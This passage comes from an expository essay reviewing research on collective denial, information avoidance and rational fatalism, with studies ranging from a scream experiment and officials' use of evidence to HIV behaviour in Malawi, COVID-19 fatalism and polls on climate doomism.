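| 0.1 | everyone accepts the news | everyone accepts the news |
| 0.25 | everyone accepts the news | either everyone accepts it or everyone denies it |
| 0.5 | everyone accepts the news | everyone denies it |

In Bénabou's model, the same people, with *s* at 0.5, face the facts when they mostly depend on themselves and deny them when they mostly depend on each other. This is partly because people who depend on each other suffer less from their own mistakes. Bénabou therefore expects collective denial where people share a fate and have few ways out. One of his examples is global warming, which people can't escape the way an employee can leave a failing company.

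In this model, worse news can either reduce denial or increase it. It makes mistakes more harmful, and news that is bad enough can lead a group in denial to accept reality. But it also increases the damage that other people's denial will do. If members of a group depend heavily on each other, or were confident to begin with, worse news can push people who had been facing the facts into denial.

Bénabou shows that when collective denial harms others, it lowers well-being on average, even if the pleasure of hope counts in full. People who know that they explain away bad news cannot fully trust good news. In the example above, a member of a group in denial who remembers hearing good news can be only 80 percent sure that it was good. This loss of confidence when the news is good offsets the hope gained when it is bad, leaving only the damage from carrying on.

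A second version of the model covers information avoidance, in which people choose beforehand whether to learn the truth. They dislike early news because the pain of a bad surprise outweighs the pleasure of a good one. Ignorance spreads when other people's ignorance adds to the risk each person faces, because learning the truth becomes more frightening, but it tends to limit itself when it reduces that risk.

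### An experiment with screams

Bénabou supported the theory with experiments on individuals, historical studies and official reports on disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Such cases show groups ignoring warnings but cannot show that one person's ignorance caused another's. In *Heads in the Sand*, Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) tested for this effect directly with 465 participants at the University of Nottingham.

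Participants sat in groups of about 27, wearing headphones. A lottery decided whether a group would spend the last four minutes of the session in silence or listening to unpredictable human screams. Each person could learn the result "Now" or "Later", which meant just before the screams might begin. Choosing "Now" was free, and each person who chose it lowered the volume of any screams for the whole group by about 2 points on a scale from 50 to 100.

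To change what participants expected of each other, the researchers told some groups that 80 percent of an earlier group had chosen "Later" and told others that 20 percent had. They also explained that similar behavior would put the volume of the screams at about 90 in the first case and 60 in the second. On average, participants who heard the high figure expected 59 percent of their own group to avoid the information, while those who heard the low figure expected 37 percent to do so.

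Avoidance was 24 percent among those who heard the low figure and 33 percent among those who heard the high one. Sonderegger and colleagues estimate from these results that when someone expects the share of others avoiding the information to be 10 percentage points higher, they become about 5 points more likely to avoid it themselves.

This is fairly weak evidence. If the figures had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 4.5 percent of the time, which barely meets the usual standard of 5 percent. That calculation also treats the 465 participants as separate cases, although the researchers assigned the high or low figure to 17 whole sessions. If something else about a session, such as the time of day, affected everyone in it, chance could more easily have produced the result. This is less of a worry because participants could not talk to each other before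 choosing. The estimated effect also grew to about 12 points when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

The researchers also asked participants how they would feel on learning the result. Those who heard the high figure expected to feel worse if they learned that screams were coming, but no different if they learned that there would be silence. This fits Bénabou's explanation better than simple conformity, since people who merely like to do what others do should find "Now" less attractive whichever result it brings. But the high figure also unintentionally made participants think screams were more likely, which may explain part of the effect. Participants also heard how loud the screams would probably be, so the result does not depend on the noise being other people's fault, and a machine that turned up the volume might have had the same effect.

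Finally, participants said what they would choose if 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the others avoided the information. The computer used these answers for one person in each group, so participants had a reason to answer seriously.

| Pattern of choices | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Always find out | 42% |
| Avoid only if enough others avoid | 21% |
| Avoid only if few others avoid | 19% |
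| Always avoid | 9% |
| Switch back and forth | 9% |

Almost as many people resisted the ignorance of others as followed it. Sonderegger and colleagues attribute the resistance to a different pattern of feeling. Someone who expects others to ignore the danger may choose to look because they already regard the future as so poor that bad news can hardly make it worse, while good news would be a great relief.

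Avoidance rose even though the two groups were so evenly balanced, because of what each group already expected. On average, followers switched to avoidance once about half of the others avoided the information. The high figure raised their expectations from 35 percent to 62 percent, which was above that threshold, and their avoidance rose from 24 to 43 percent. Resisters switched to looking at the information at about 40 percent and already expected 42 percent, so most of them had no reason to change. News that moved expectations from 10 to 45 percent might have had the opposite result, with resisters starting to look and followers staying as they were. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to other groups, whose members may start from different expectations.

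Sonderegger and colleagues used the participants' answers to simulate groups of 13 with different mixtures of people. In a group made up only of followers, either everyone finds out or everyone ends up ignorant, depending on what they expect. Adding a few people who always avoid information can push the group toward ignorance. When 10 percent of the group were avoiders, the typical stable outcome was 22 percent avoidance, and at 20 percent it was total ignorance. The real participants could not have ended up totally ignorant, because 42 percent of them always wanted to know.

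### How officials respond to information

In Bénabou's model, people differ in how much they affect each other. If a manager ignores a failing strategy, the workers may lose their jobs, but a worker who ignores it does the manager little harm. The workers' attitude to bad news therefore depends much more on the manager's than the manager's does on theirs, and both realism and denial tend to spread down the hierarchy. The same reasoning applies to a government and its citizens, so officials' willingness to face bad news matters a great deal.

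Bénabou explains why regulators might fail to restrain a reckless market even when a crash would hurt their careers. Once the market has grown so large that any crash would be disastrous, they too have a strong incentive to believe that one won't happen. They then fail to take steps that could at least have limited the damage.

Field experiments offer some evidence on how officials respond to information, though none of it concerns a catastrophe. Earlier surveys had found that legislators often misjudge their constituents' opinions, even though anyone seeking re-election has an obvious reason to know them. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 US legislators to use a website showing what their constituents thought about public policies. Only 11 percent opened the information in one experiment and 2.3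 percent in another, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

The low rates do not show that the other legislators wanted to remain ignorant. Many may not have noticed the invitation or had time for it, and neither counts as avoidance under Golman and colleagues' definition. The accuracy finding also comes from a small sample. In the first experiment, only 55 legislators both opened the website and answered the survey that measured what they had learned.

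Mayors in Brazil were much more interested in evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, received tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn how well an early childhood programme had worked elsewhere. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who learned the result generally moved their estimates towards it, although about a quarter did not change theirs.

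In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues took 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited a random group of them to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of the towns whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the chance that a mayor's town sent them by 10 percentage points.

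The contrast with the American legislators has several possible causes. The Brazilian researchers worked through a municipal association that the mayors knew, and they reached people who had already travelled to a convention. A mayor can also order reminder letters without anyone else's vote, while a legislator who learns what constituents want still has to persuade colleagues. In terms of the dam example, the mayors' *G* was high, and their dread was presumably close to zero because reminder letters are not a frightening subject. The Brazilian results therefore show that officials will seek and use information that is easy to act on and pleasant or neutral to hear. They do not show what the same mayors would do with a report that their town was likely to flood.

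For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show policymakers, development workers and researchers the results of studies of aid programmes. Beforehand, the policymakers expected better results than the other participants and were more certain, although they said they knew less about the programmes. Participants as a whole changed their minds more after good news than after bad news.

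Participants also paid too little attention to how precise a study was, which Vivalt calls "variance neglect". Suppose an official expects a programme to raise test scores by 10 points, give or take 5, and a study finds no effect. The official's estimate should fall to 5 if the study is also accurate to within 5 points, but only to 8 if it is accurate to within 10. An official who neglects precision makes much the same change in both cases, and so overreacts to imprecise studies or underreacts to precise ones.

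The evidence on good and bad news is mixed. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and found little sign of it, though their test was not very precise. In both studies, "bad news" meant that a programme worked less well than hoped. An official can hear this without fear, so even a clear bias against such news would be only suggestive evidence of how officials respond to a warning of disaster.

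### What voters reward

Officials may also neglect a danger they understand because they gain nothing by preventing it. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested this in 2009 by comparing American election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness before one. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, so a government that spends to win votes will waste much money and leave its citizens in more danger.

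Officials can neglect prevention without dreading a threat or deceiving themselves about it. When a flood is prevented, there are no survivors to thank the official, and if it would have come ten years later, a successor would get the credit. An official who has read the whole engineer's report may still prefer to spend the money on something voters will notice.

The finding comes from election records, not an experiment, so something else about the places that received relief may explain part of it. It also concerns natural disasters, which are familiar and fairly frequent. Voters have seen relief arrive after many floods, but they have no comparable experience of a catastrophe that could happen only once, and there may be no relief to reward after such a catastrophe.

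In the Brazilian study, some mayors had reached their term limit and could not run again. If re-election were the main reason to learn about policy, these mayors should have been less interested, but they were about as likely as the others to attend the talk and adopt the letters. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that officials have other reasons to govern well. Adopting a cheap way to collect taxes is also a much easier test of their motives than building an expensive flood wall.

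Avoidance and incentives can also reinforce each other. Voters who would rather not think about floods are unlikely to notice who prepared for one, so officials have less reason to prepare. Those officials then gain less from reading a report on flood risk, and even mild dread is enough to stop them from reading it.

### Officials who do not want to know

A mayor who avoids an engineer's report out of dread is hard to tell apart from one who has read it and thinks repairs won't win votes, because both do nothing and say little. It is similarly hard to tell whether lawmakers who stay silent about warnings of AI catastrophe are avoiding the subject or see no political gain in raising it.

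Private conduct is the most revealing evidence of whether people believe a falsehood or merely go along with it. Bénabou points out that people who merely go along should still act on the truth when nobody is watching. A mayor who knows that the dam is unsafe will quietly buy flood insurance or move to higher ground, while one in denial will do neither.

By this test, many people involved in the 2008 financial crisis were sincerely deluded. Bénabou cites Cheng and others, who found that managers who packaged mortgages for investors were more likely than lawyers and financial analysts outside the business to buy a house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell as prices fell. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30 percent of its stock until the last day, and lost their savings along with their jobs. If they had understood the danger and kept quiet for the sake of their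 bonuses, they would have had good reason to sell.

The test works only if the official personally has something to lose. A mayor who lives on a hill has no need to move, whatever they believe. The test also cannot distinguish denial from an honest mistake, because a mayor who read the report carefully and wrongly concluded that the dam is sound will not buy insurance either.

Offering officials a report in different ways can help distinguish their reasons for avoiding it. Some want to know what it says but do not want anyone to be able to prove that they knew, since knowledge creates a duty to act. These officials would probably read the report if doing so left no record, but decline it if they had to sign for it. Officials who dread the news would probably decline it either way.

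| The official | Report that leaves no trace | Report that requires a signature | Private precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads the news | declines | declines | none |
| Fears the duty that comes with knowing | reads | declines | takes them if the news is bad |
| Knows, and gains nothing by acting | has no reason to refuse | has little reason to refuse | has already taken them |
| Honestly thinks there is no danger | may not bother | may not bother | none |

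Refusals are informative only if the official has clearly received the offer and reading takes almost no time, which was not true of the website for American legislators. Bénabou mentions confidential warnings that leaders ignored, including an Enron vice-president's memo to the chief executive before the company collapsed. But a memo is a written record, so a leader could ignore one out of fear of responsibility as well as denial.

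Changing the reward is a limited way to test whether an official has been avoiding information, because it can prompt action either way. If a national government paid towns for every dam they repaired, a mayor who already knew about the cracks would start work at once. But the payment would also raise *G* for a mayor who had avoided the report, and could persuade that mayor to read it. Both would then repair the dam, and the only difference would be that the second mayor first had to find out what was wrong.

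The payment might therefore be worth making even if no one knows which kind of mayor is in office. More information would help much less, because one kind of mayor already has it and the other does not want it. For groups in denial, Bénabou recommends protections for whistleblowers, a free press and official devil's advocates, all of which make bad news harder to suppress. He argues that a group has to set these up in advance, because once bad news arrives, its members may all prefer not to hear it.

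## How a greater danger can lead to less precaution

A person can believe bad news about a danger and become less careful as a result. Someone who thinks that sex with an infected partner almost always passes on HIV may conclude, after a few such encounters, that they already have the virus and that precautions can no longer protect them. Economists call this response "rational fatalism" because a person who wants to stay healthy can arrive at it without any mistake in reasoning. It is the opposite of risk compensation, the usual expectation that people take more care when an activity becomes more dangerous.

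### Repeated exposure to one danger

Suppose a person faces *n* exposures to a disease, each with a separate chance *p* of infecting them. They escape every time with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so their total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Giving up one exposure lowers that total by

*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

Here *p* is the chance that the exposure they gave up would have infected them, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that none of the others will. Avoiding one exposure helps only a person who escapes all the rest. As the danger grows, the first chance rises and the second falls. With ten exposures, giving up one lowers the total risk by about 0.009 when *p* is 0.01, by 0.039 when *p* is 0.1 and by only 0.001 when *p* is 0.5. The benefit is greatest when *p* equals 1/*n*, or 10 percent in this case. Past that point, each increase in the danger weakens the reason to skip an exposure.

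| Risk per exposure | Total risk from ten exposures | Reduction from giving up one | Reduction from giving up five | Reduction from giving up all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 points | 4.7 points | 9.6 points |
| 10% | 65.1% | 3.9 points | 24.2 points | 65.1 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 3.0 points | 99.9 points |

In the last column, the benefit keeps growing with the danger. A person who could avoid every exposure would have more reason to do so if the disease were deadlier. Rational fatalism therefore depends on exposures that people cannot avoid, because they have already happened or because a condom may break or a partner may ignore a refusal.

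The formula goes back to O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Risky Behavior Among Youths*. It implies that exaggerating a danger can remove the reason for caution. The actual risk of catching HIV from one unprotected act with an infected partner is about 1 in 1,000. Over 100 acts in a year, that adds up to about 10 percent, and halving the number of acts lowers the risk by 4.6 percentage points. But if a person believes that each act carries a 50 percent risk, infection looks certain with either 50 or 100 acts, so cutting down seems pointless.

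### Who becomes fatalistic first

The turning point, 1/*n*, is lower for people with more exposures, so the same news can make some people more careful and others less. Suppose the believed risk per exposure rises from 2 to 10 percent. For someone with two exposures, the benefit of giving one up rises from 2 to 9 percentage points. For someone with 50, it falls from 0.7 points to less than 0.1.

The economist Michael Kremer argues in *Integrating Behavioral Choice into Epidemiological Models of AIDS* (1996) that a higher risk of HIV gives people with few partners a reason to cut back, while people with many partners may cut back only slightly or even become more active. People still looking for partners are then more likely, on average, to have HIV.

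For example, take 90 people who each have one partner a year and 10 who each have nine. Each group accounts for half of the available partnerships. If the cautious 90 halve their activity and the other 10 change nothing, the active group's share rises to two-thirds. If 5 percent of the cautious group and 30 percent of the active group have the virus, the chance that a randomly met partner is infected rises from 17.5 to about 21.7 percent, even though no one new has caught it. The higher risk can then make more people cut back or give up, and the cycle can repeat.

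Kremer concludes that, because of this feedback, two societies with the same disease could settle at different levels of infection, and that early public health work may help a society reach the lower level. As in Bénabou's account of denial, people's responses to a danger make it worse for everyone else, but Kremer's theory does not involve information avoidance or self-deception.

### An experiment in Malawi

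In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death* (2022), the economist Jason Kerwin reports a field experiment that tested whether people respond this way. He ran it in 2012 in Zomba, a district of southern Malawi where earlier researchers had heard people reason fatalistically about HIV. He chose 70 villages at random, surveyed 1,503 sexually active adults, and surveyed 1,292 of them again one to four months later. In half the villages, interviewers ended the first survey by explaining that a person who has regular unprotected sex with an infected partner has about a 10 percent chance of catching the virus in a year.

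The actual risk of catching HIV was far below what most people believed. Nearly half of the participants thought that a single unprotected act with an infected person was certain to transmit the virus. A school textbook may have encouraged this belief, since its only reference to the transmission rate was a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex. By the second survey, uninformed participants on average put the risk from a year with an infected partner at 91 percent, while informed participants put it at just over 50 percent.

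Kerwin used the two theories' opposite predictions about reassuring news. If people compensate for risk, those who learn that sex is safer than they thought should have more of it. If some people have given up, they should learn from the same news that they still have something to protect, and have less sex.

On average, the information raised sexual activity by 11 percent. But among the tenth of participants who initially gave the highest estimates of the risk, it cut activity by 49 percent, or about 0.8 acts a week. A drop this large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.001), and the drop was larger among people who had been more sexually active at the start, as the formula predicts.

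These people also became about 25 percentage points more likely to say they had taken an HIV test. The size of this increase is doubtful, because people in the district report over four times as many tests as official records show. In the villages that received no information, such people had tested less than their neighbours. Fatalism can therefore look like information avoidance, but the reason is different, because a person who is already sure of the result has nothing to learn from a test, even if they do not dread it.

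### How far the Malawi result can be trusted

The fatalistic group contained only 112 people, and Kerwin relied on their own reports of their sexual activity over the past week. Part of the effect came from people who received no information. Among participants with the highest estimates, weekly sex acts fell from 1.7 to 0.9 in the informed villages but rose from 1.9 to 2.6 in the others. The rise could be due to growing fatalism or to chance. The fall is more convincing because it is statistically significant by itself.

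Kerwin could randomise the information participants received but not their initial estimates of the risk. Those with high estimates were older and had been sexually active for longer. The result held when he adjusted for these and many other differences, and when he divided the participants into five, fifteen or twenty groups instead of ten. But it depends on how he measured belief. He multiplied participants' estimate of the risk from an infected partner by the share of attractive local people they thought had HIV. When he analysed the two separately, only the share thought to have HIV produced the pattern. Kerwin (2020) registered the trial eight years after running it, but he had already used the same measure in a paper written before the experiment, which eases the worry that he picked it because it produced the result.

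The formula fits the data badly. Participants had sex nearly twice a week on average, and by the formula even ten exposures would put the turning point at a risk of 10 percent per act. The typical uninformed participant put the risk from one act with a random partner at about 40 percent. If people had reasoned by the formula, most should have been fatalistic, yet nine-tenths showed no sign of it and the turning point seemed to be above 80 percent. Kerwin suggests that people may use a cruder rule, under which they feel safe up to some amount of exposure and doomed beyond it. His experiment is therefore better evidence that this kind of fatalism exists than that people reach it by calculation.

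In an earlier analysis of the same data, *People think it's easy to contract HIV. That's a good thing, right?*, Kerwin estimated that a 10 percent rise in perceived risk led the average participant to have 6 percent less sex, while people who had started with estimates above 75 percent responded in the opposite direction. Such an estimate divides the change in behavior by the change in belief. *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (Vilfort and Zhang, 2023) explains that this works only if the information affects behavior through that one belief. In Malawi, participants also lowered their estimates of how many local people had HIV. The direct comparison between informed and uninformed villages does not need this assumption, so its result is safer to rely on.

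### Other studies of HIV

In most other experiments, people have taken more care when told that a danger was greater. Dupas (2011), in *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information*, told Kenyan teenagers how the risk of infection varied with a partner's age, and teenage pregnancies fell by 28 percent. Pregnancy is a more reliable measure of behavior than interview answers. The information was also easy to use, since a girl who learned that older men were riskier partners could choose someone her own age. The table above gives a reason to expect this result. People can come to see each precaution as useless when they hear that a danger is great everywhere, but hearing that it is greater in one place gives them a reason to stay away from that place.

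*Learning from Others’ HIV Testing* found that when more people in a rural Malawian community learned their test results, their neighbours lowered their estimates of how many deaths AIDS caused and used condoms less. This is risk compensation again, consistent with the average effect in Kerwin's experiment. It would conflict with his main finding only if the most pessimistic people had responded like everyone else.

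*Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* reports a later experiment, also in Malawi, that gave adults aged 45 and over accurate information about their chances of survival, which many of them had underestimated. A year later they took fewer sexual risks. Good news had also made the most frightened people in Zomba more careful, because they had been fatalistic. In this experiment, though, the main reason was apparently that participants now expected people with HIV to live longer, which meant that more potential partners would be infected. They became more careful because one danger seemed greater, as people normally do.

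Kerwin also cites a study by Erick Gong, who found that people who had expected to be HIV-positive but tested negative cut their risky sex by 59 percent. This supports the idea that people who think they are doomed stop protecting themselves. However, a negative test removes the belief that one is already infected much more directly than a lesson about transmission rates does. Nobody seems to have repeated Kerwin's experiment directly, so the evidence that the size of a risk can make people fatalistic still comes largely from 112 people.

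### Experiments during COVID-19

For *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues ran an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. They showed one group a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was, another group a low one, and a third group no estimate. Most participants had thought the virus far more infectious than experts did, and the estimates partly corrected them. People led to believe that the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others. Akesson and colleagues call this the "fatalism effect".

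The experiment had a much larger sample than Kerwin's, but it measured what people said they would do, which is often a poor guide to what they do. As Kerwin points out, the theory predicts fatalism only among people with high initial estimates, but Akesson and colleagues found no difference between people with high and low estimates. Participants may have overestimated infectiousness so much that nearly all of them had already passed the turning point. In that case, the experiment cannot distinguish rational fatalism from any other reason why a frightening number might discourage precaution.

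Vilfort and Zhang's condition is a problem here too, because a high estimate may have changed more than participants' beliefs about infectiousness. Some may have taken it as a sign that distancing had already failed, and others may have found it depressing. Either reaction could have made them less willing to act, even if they never worked out the value of one more precaution.

In *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hayes and Clerk (2021) varied what people thought effort could achieve. On March 27, 2020, they randomly assigned 851 Americans to read one of two opinion pieces or none. Both began with the same paragraph describing the virus as an invisible killer. One then argued that the virus was unstoppable and should be left to run its course. The other argued that distancing worked and would buy time for a vaccine.

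| Compared with reading nothing | Fatalism | Support for distancing and similar measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Unstoppable" piece | up (*d* = 0.17) | no change (*d* = 0.00) |
| "Distancing works" piece | down (*d* = 0.22) | up (*d* = 0.21) |

People who scored higher on fatalism supported these measures much less (*r* = −0.78), but the causal effect is smaller than that correlation suggests, because the fatalism scale partly measured the same attitude, with statements such as "Staying home can make all the difference". Even if fatalism explained the whole correlation, a rise of 0.17 would lower support by only about 0.13, and an experiment with groups this small could easily miss such an effect. The lack of change is therefore weak evidence that fatalistic messages are harmless. The second piece gives a clearer result, since a frightening description followed by evidence that effort works made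 people slightly more willing to act.

Fear and fatalism are not consistently related. More fatalistic people in Hayes and Clerk's sample were less afraid. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* found the reverse in Switzerland, where people who feared COVID-19 more were more fatalistic, and found no relation in Israel. These results are only correlations and could reflect different circumstances in the three countries, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that frightening people generally makes them give up.

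### A catastrophe that strikes everyone at once

People meet a virus through many separate exposures, and one may catch it while a neighbour stays well. When a dam bursts, everyone below it is flooded together. For a single catastrophe of this kind, the value of acting is

(risk without action − risk with action) × loss

The value of a precaution depends on how much it lowers the risk, so a high risk does not reduce that value. Suppose a flood would reduce a town's well-being by 1,000 units. If the risk is 90 percent and repairs would cut it to 80 percent, the repairs are worth 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 units. If the risk is 5 percent and repairs would cut it to 4 percent, they are worth 10. The town should be willing to spend up to ten times as much in the first case, even though it will probably be flooded anyway. Repairs that required giving up 50 units would be worthwhile in the first case but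 not in the second.

The first project reduces risk by more than the second because it starts from a larger risk. It also doubles the town's chance of survival, from 10 to 20 percent. Comparing only the fraction of risk removed can make the second project look better, since it removes a fifth and the first removes a ninth.

A high probability can discourage action only if people take it as a sign that effort would change little. Sometimes that inference is reasonable. For example, if a repair always halves the odds of a disaster, it can reduce them from 3 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, which lowers the probability from 75% to 60%.

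| Risk without repairs | Risk with repairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 points |
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 point |

As with repeated exposures, the benefit rises with the risk and then falls, but it falls late. Repairs still help more when the risk without them is 90 percent than when it is 5 percent, and they help less only when that risk is above about 97 percent. Someone who gives up at 90 percent must think that effort is much less effective than this, or very burdensome.

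The formula for repeated exposures also applies when a catastrophe has several separate possible causes. Suppose a valley lies below ten dams, each with a 50 percent chance of failing, and the failure of any one would flood the valley. Repairing one dam lowers the risk of a flood by only 0.1 percentage points if the other nine are left unrepaired, but by 50 points if the other nine are sound. If ten towns are each responsible for one dam, each town has almost no reason to pay for repairs unless it expects the others to do so. It can therefore be stable for all ten towns to repair their dams or for none to, as in the example of the two mayors and their reports, although here no one is avoiding bad news.

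The chance that a disaster will *ever* happen also leaves out when it happens. If a dam has a 50 percent chance of failing each year and nobody can repair it permanently, it will almost certainly fail eventually, on average in the second year. Emergency work that makes the first year completely safe barely changes the chance of an eventual flood, but it delays the average failure by a year, which gives people time to move away or find a better repair. Likewise, being infected with HIV ten years from now is much better than being infected now.

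Surveys usually ask people only how likely a catastrophe is, so they cannot distinguish fatalists from pessimists. To tell them apart, pollsters have to ask how likely the catastrophe is if governments do nothing and how likely it is if governments do all they reasonably can.

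## Believing that it is too late or out of human hands

People who think a catastrophe cannot be prevented can have different reasons. Some believe the time to prevent it has passed. Others believe God or nature is causing it, so no policy can affect the cause. Others accept that people are causing it but doubt that people can control it. These beliefs about timing, cause and control do not always go together. Someone may think that God will end the world but not for a thousand years, or that humans are heating the planet and could still stop.

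### Beliefs about the end of the world

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) measured these beliefs separately. According to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026), earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near. Billet and his colleagues developed a questionnaire called the End of World Beliefs Scale in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada.

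They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. After answering the questionnaire, each participant read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), the options included spending 10 percent of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

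| Part of the scale | What it measures | How people with higher scores responded to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | how soon the end will come | rated it more severe, supported more extreme action |
| Human cause | whether people will bring the end about | rated it more severe |
| Divine cause | whether God or another supernatural force will | supported less extreme action |
| Personal control | how much influence one has over the end | supported more extreme action |
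| Emotional valence | whether the end will be good or bad | tolerated more risk and supported more extreme action if they thought it would be good |

About a third of participants agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. These people supported costly prevention more than others did, which suggests that they had not given up on the future. One reason may be that the questions about how close the end is measured when people expected it, but not whether they thought anyone could stop it. A person who expects a nuclear war within 20 years may still think a treaty would prevent it.

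The weaker support among people who expect a divine cause looks more like fatalism, since they would see no point in trying to prevent something God has already decided. But they may think that resisting God's plan would be wrong rather than useless, or they may dislike giving a government such drastic powers.

All of these results are correlations. The researchers randomised which risk people read about, not what they believed about the end of the world, so something else could explain both participants' beliefs and their responses. A person who distrusts the government, for example, may both expect the end soon and be willing to overthrow it. The results held when Billet and colleagues adjusted for neuroticism, conservatism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking, but they could not adjust for every possible factor. Closeness and severity also overlap to some extent, because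 someone who expects a war to end the world soon will rate war as a severe risk.

According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.39, which is fairly strong for a survey of this kind but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Billet and colleagues could not explain why people who thought the end would be good supported extreme action to prevent it. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet suggested that people who expect a utopia afterwards and see a role for themselves in bringing it about can tolerate threats that distress others. That would explain why they tolerate more risk, but not why they want martial law. Some people may agree more readily with dramatic statements, including "the end will be a good thing" and "the government should take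 over".

People also mean different things by "the end of the world." Billet said some mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilization, and some the destruction of the Earth itself.

Fatalists may not fully believe what they tell pollsters. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which 8 percent of people around the world said the apocalypse would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended. Few of them seem to have lost sleep over it or taken out large loans they expected never to repay. The essay suggests that some people enjoy such predictions more than they fear them, and that predictions of climate breakdown may have the same appeal.

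If people say the world will end in seven months but carry on as usual, their behavior is good evidence that they are insincere. Ordinary behavior is weaker evidence of insincerity among Billet's participants, whose average age was 50, because people who expect the world to end in 30 years still have to pay rent until then.

### How many people think it is too late for the climate

*I have no future*, an article on countering climate doomism, argues that science does not support the belief that it is too late, because people can still do much to limit warming.

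Estimates of how many people hold this belief depend heavily on the question asked. Four surveys of Americans between November 2025 and March 2026 produced figures from 9 to 62 percent.

| Survey | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, December 2025 | it is already too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
| Ipsos, January–February 2026 | climate change is "beyond our control" and it is too late to do anything about it | 21% |
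| Yale and George Mason universities, November 2025 | feel hopeless when thinking about global warming | 40% |
| Pew Research Center, March 2026 | countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | 62% |

YouGov asked people to choose the view closest to their own. Nine percent thought it was too late, and 40 percent said people could still avoid the worst effects, but only through drastic change. Seventeen percent thought current efforts would be enough, and 9 percent thought no effort was needed.

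The statement in Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026) is more extreme, because if people can no longer do anything about climate change, they can't avoid its worst effects either. Yet more than twice as many Americans agreed with it as with the other statement. Each sample had about 1,000 people, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The question format probably matters, since many people will agree with a statement when they aren't shown an alternative.

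The Ipsos statement also combines two ideas. People who think the climate changes naturally can agree that it is "beyond our control" without expecting a catastrophe. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2023) found that 14 percent of Americans in December 2022 agreed with a simpler statement, that it was already too late to do anything about global warming. Opinion may have changed since then, but the extra words in the Ipsos statement may also explain some of the difference.

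Across the 31 countries Ipsos surveyed, an average of 25 percent of people agreed with its statement and 48 percent disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17 percent in Britain and Canada to 62 percent in India. More people agreed than disagreed only in India and Japan, and in Japan the largest group did neither.

In *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, Kennedy and Pula (2026) report that Pew asked whether countries *will* collectively do enough, not whether they could, so the Pew figure does not measure fatalism. The share who said countries will not do enough rose by nine points in four years to 62 percent, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

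Democrats account for the rise. In 2022, 51 percent of them expected countries to fall short. In 2026, after the Trump administration had left international climate agreements and weakened limits on emissions, 69 percent did. But 87 percent of Democrats also said that the federal government was doing too little about climate change. People who thought that nothing would help would be unlikely to say this, so most Democrats seem to be pessimistic about governments rather than fatalistic about the climate.

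Questions about feelings give high figures too. The fall 2025 edition of *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 percent of Americans felt hopeless about global warming, six points more than in the spring, while 37 percent felt hopeful. blogTO's *Nearly half of young Canadians think humanity is totally doomed* (2023) describes a survey of 1,000 Canadians aged 16 to 25 in which 48 percent said that humanity was "doomed". Some may have meant that it is too late, and others that they are frightened and angry.

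Researchers can also look for fatalists by the pattern of their answers to several questions. *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* sorts people in England aged 50 and over into five groups in this way. It classifies 11.1 percent as aware of the risk but fatalistic and 5.8 percent as dismissive of it. Among older people in England, fatalism about climate change appears more common than outright disbelief.

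### Mistaking what other people believe

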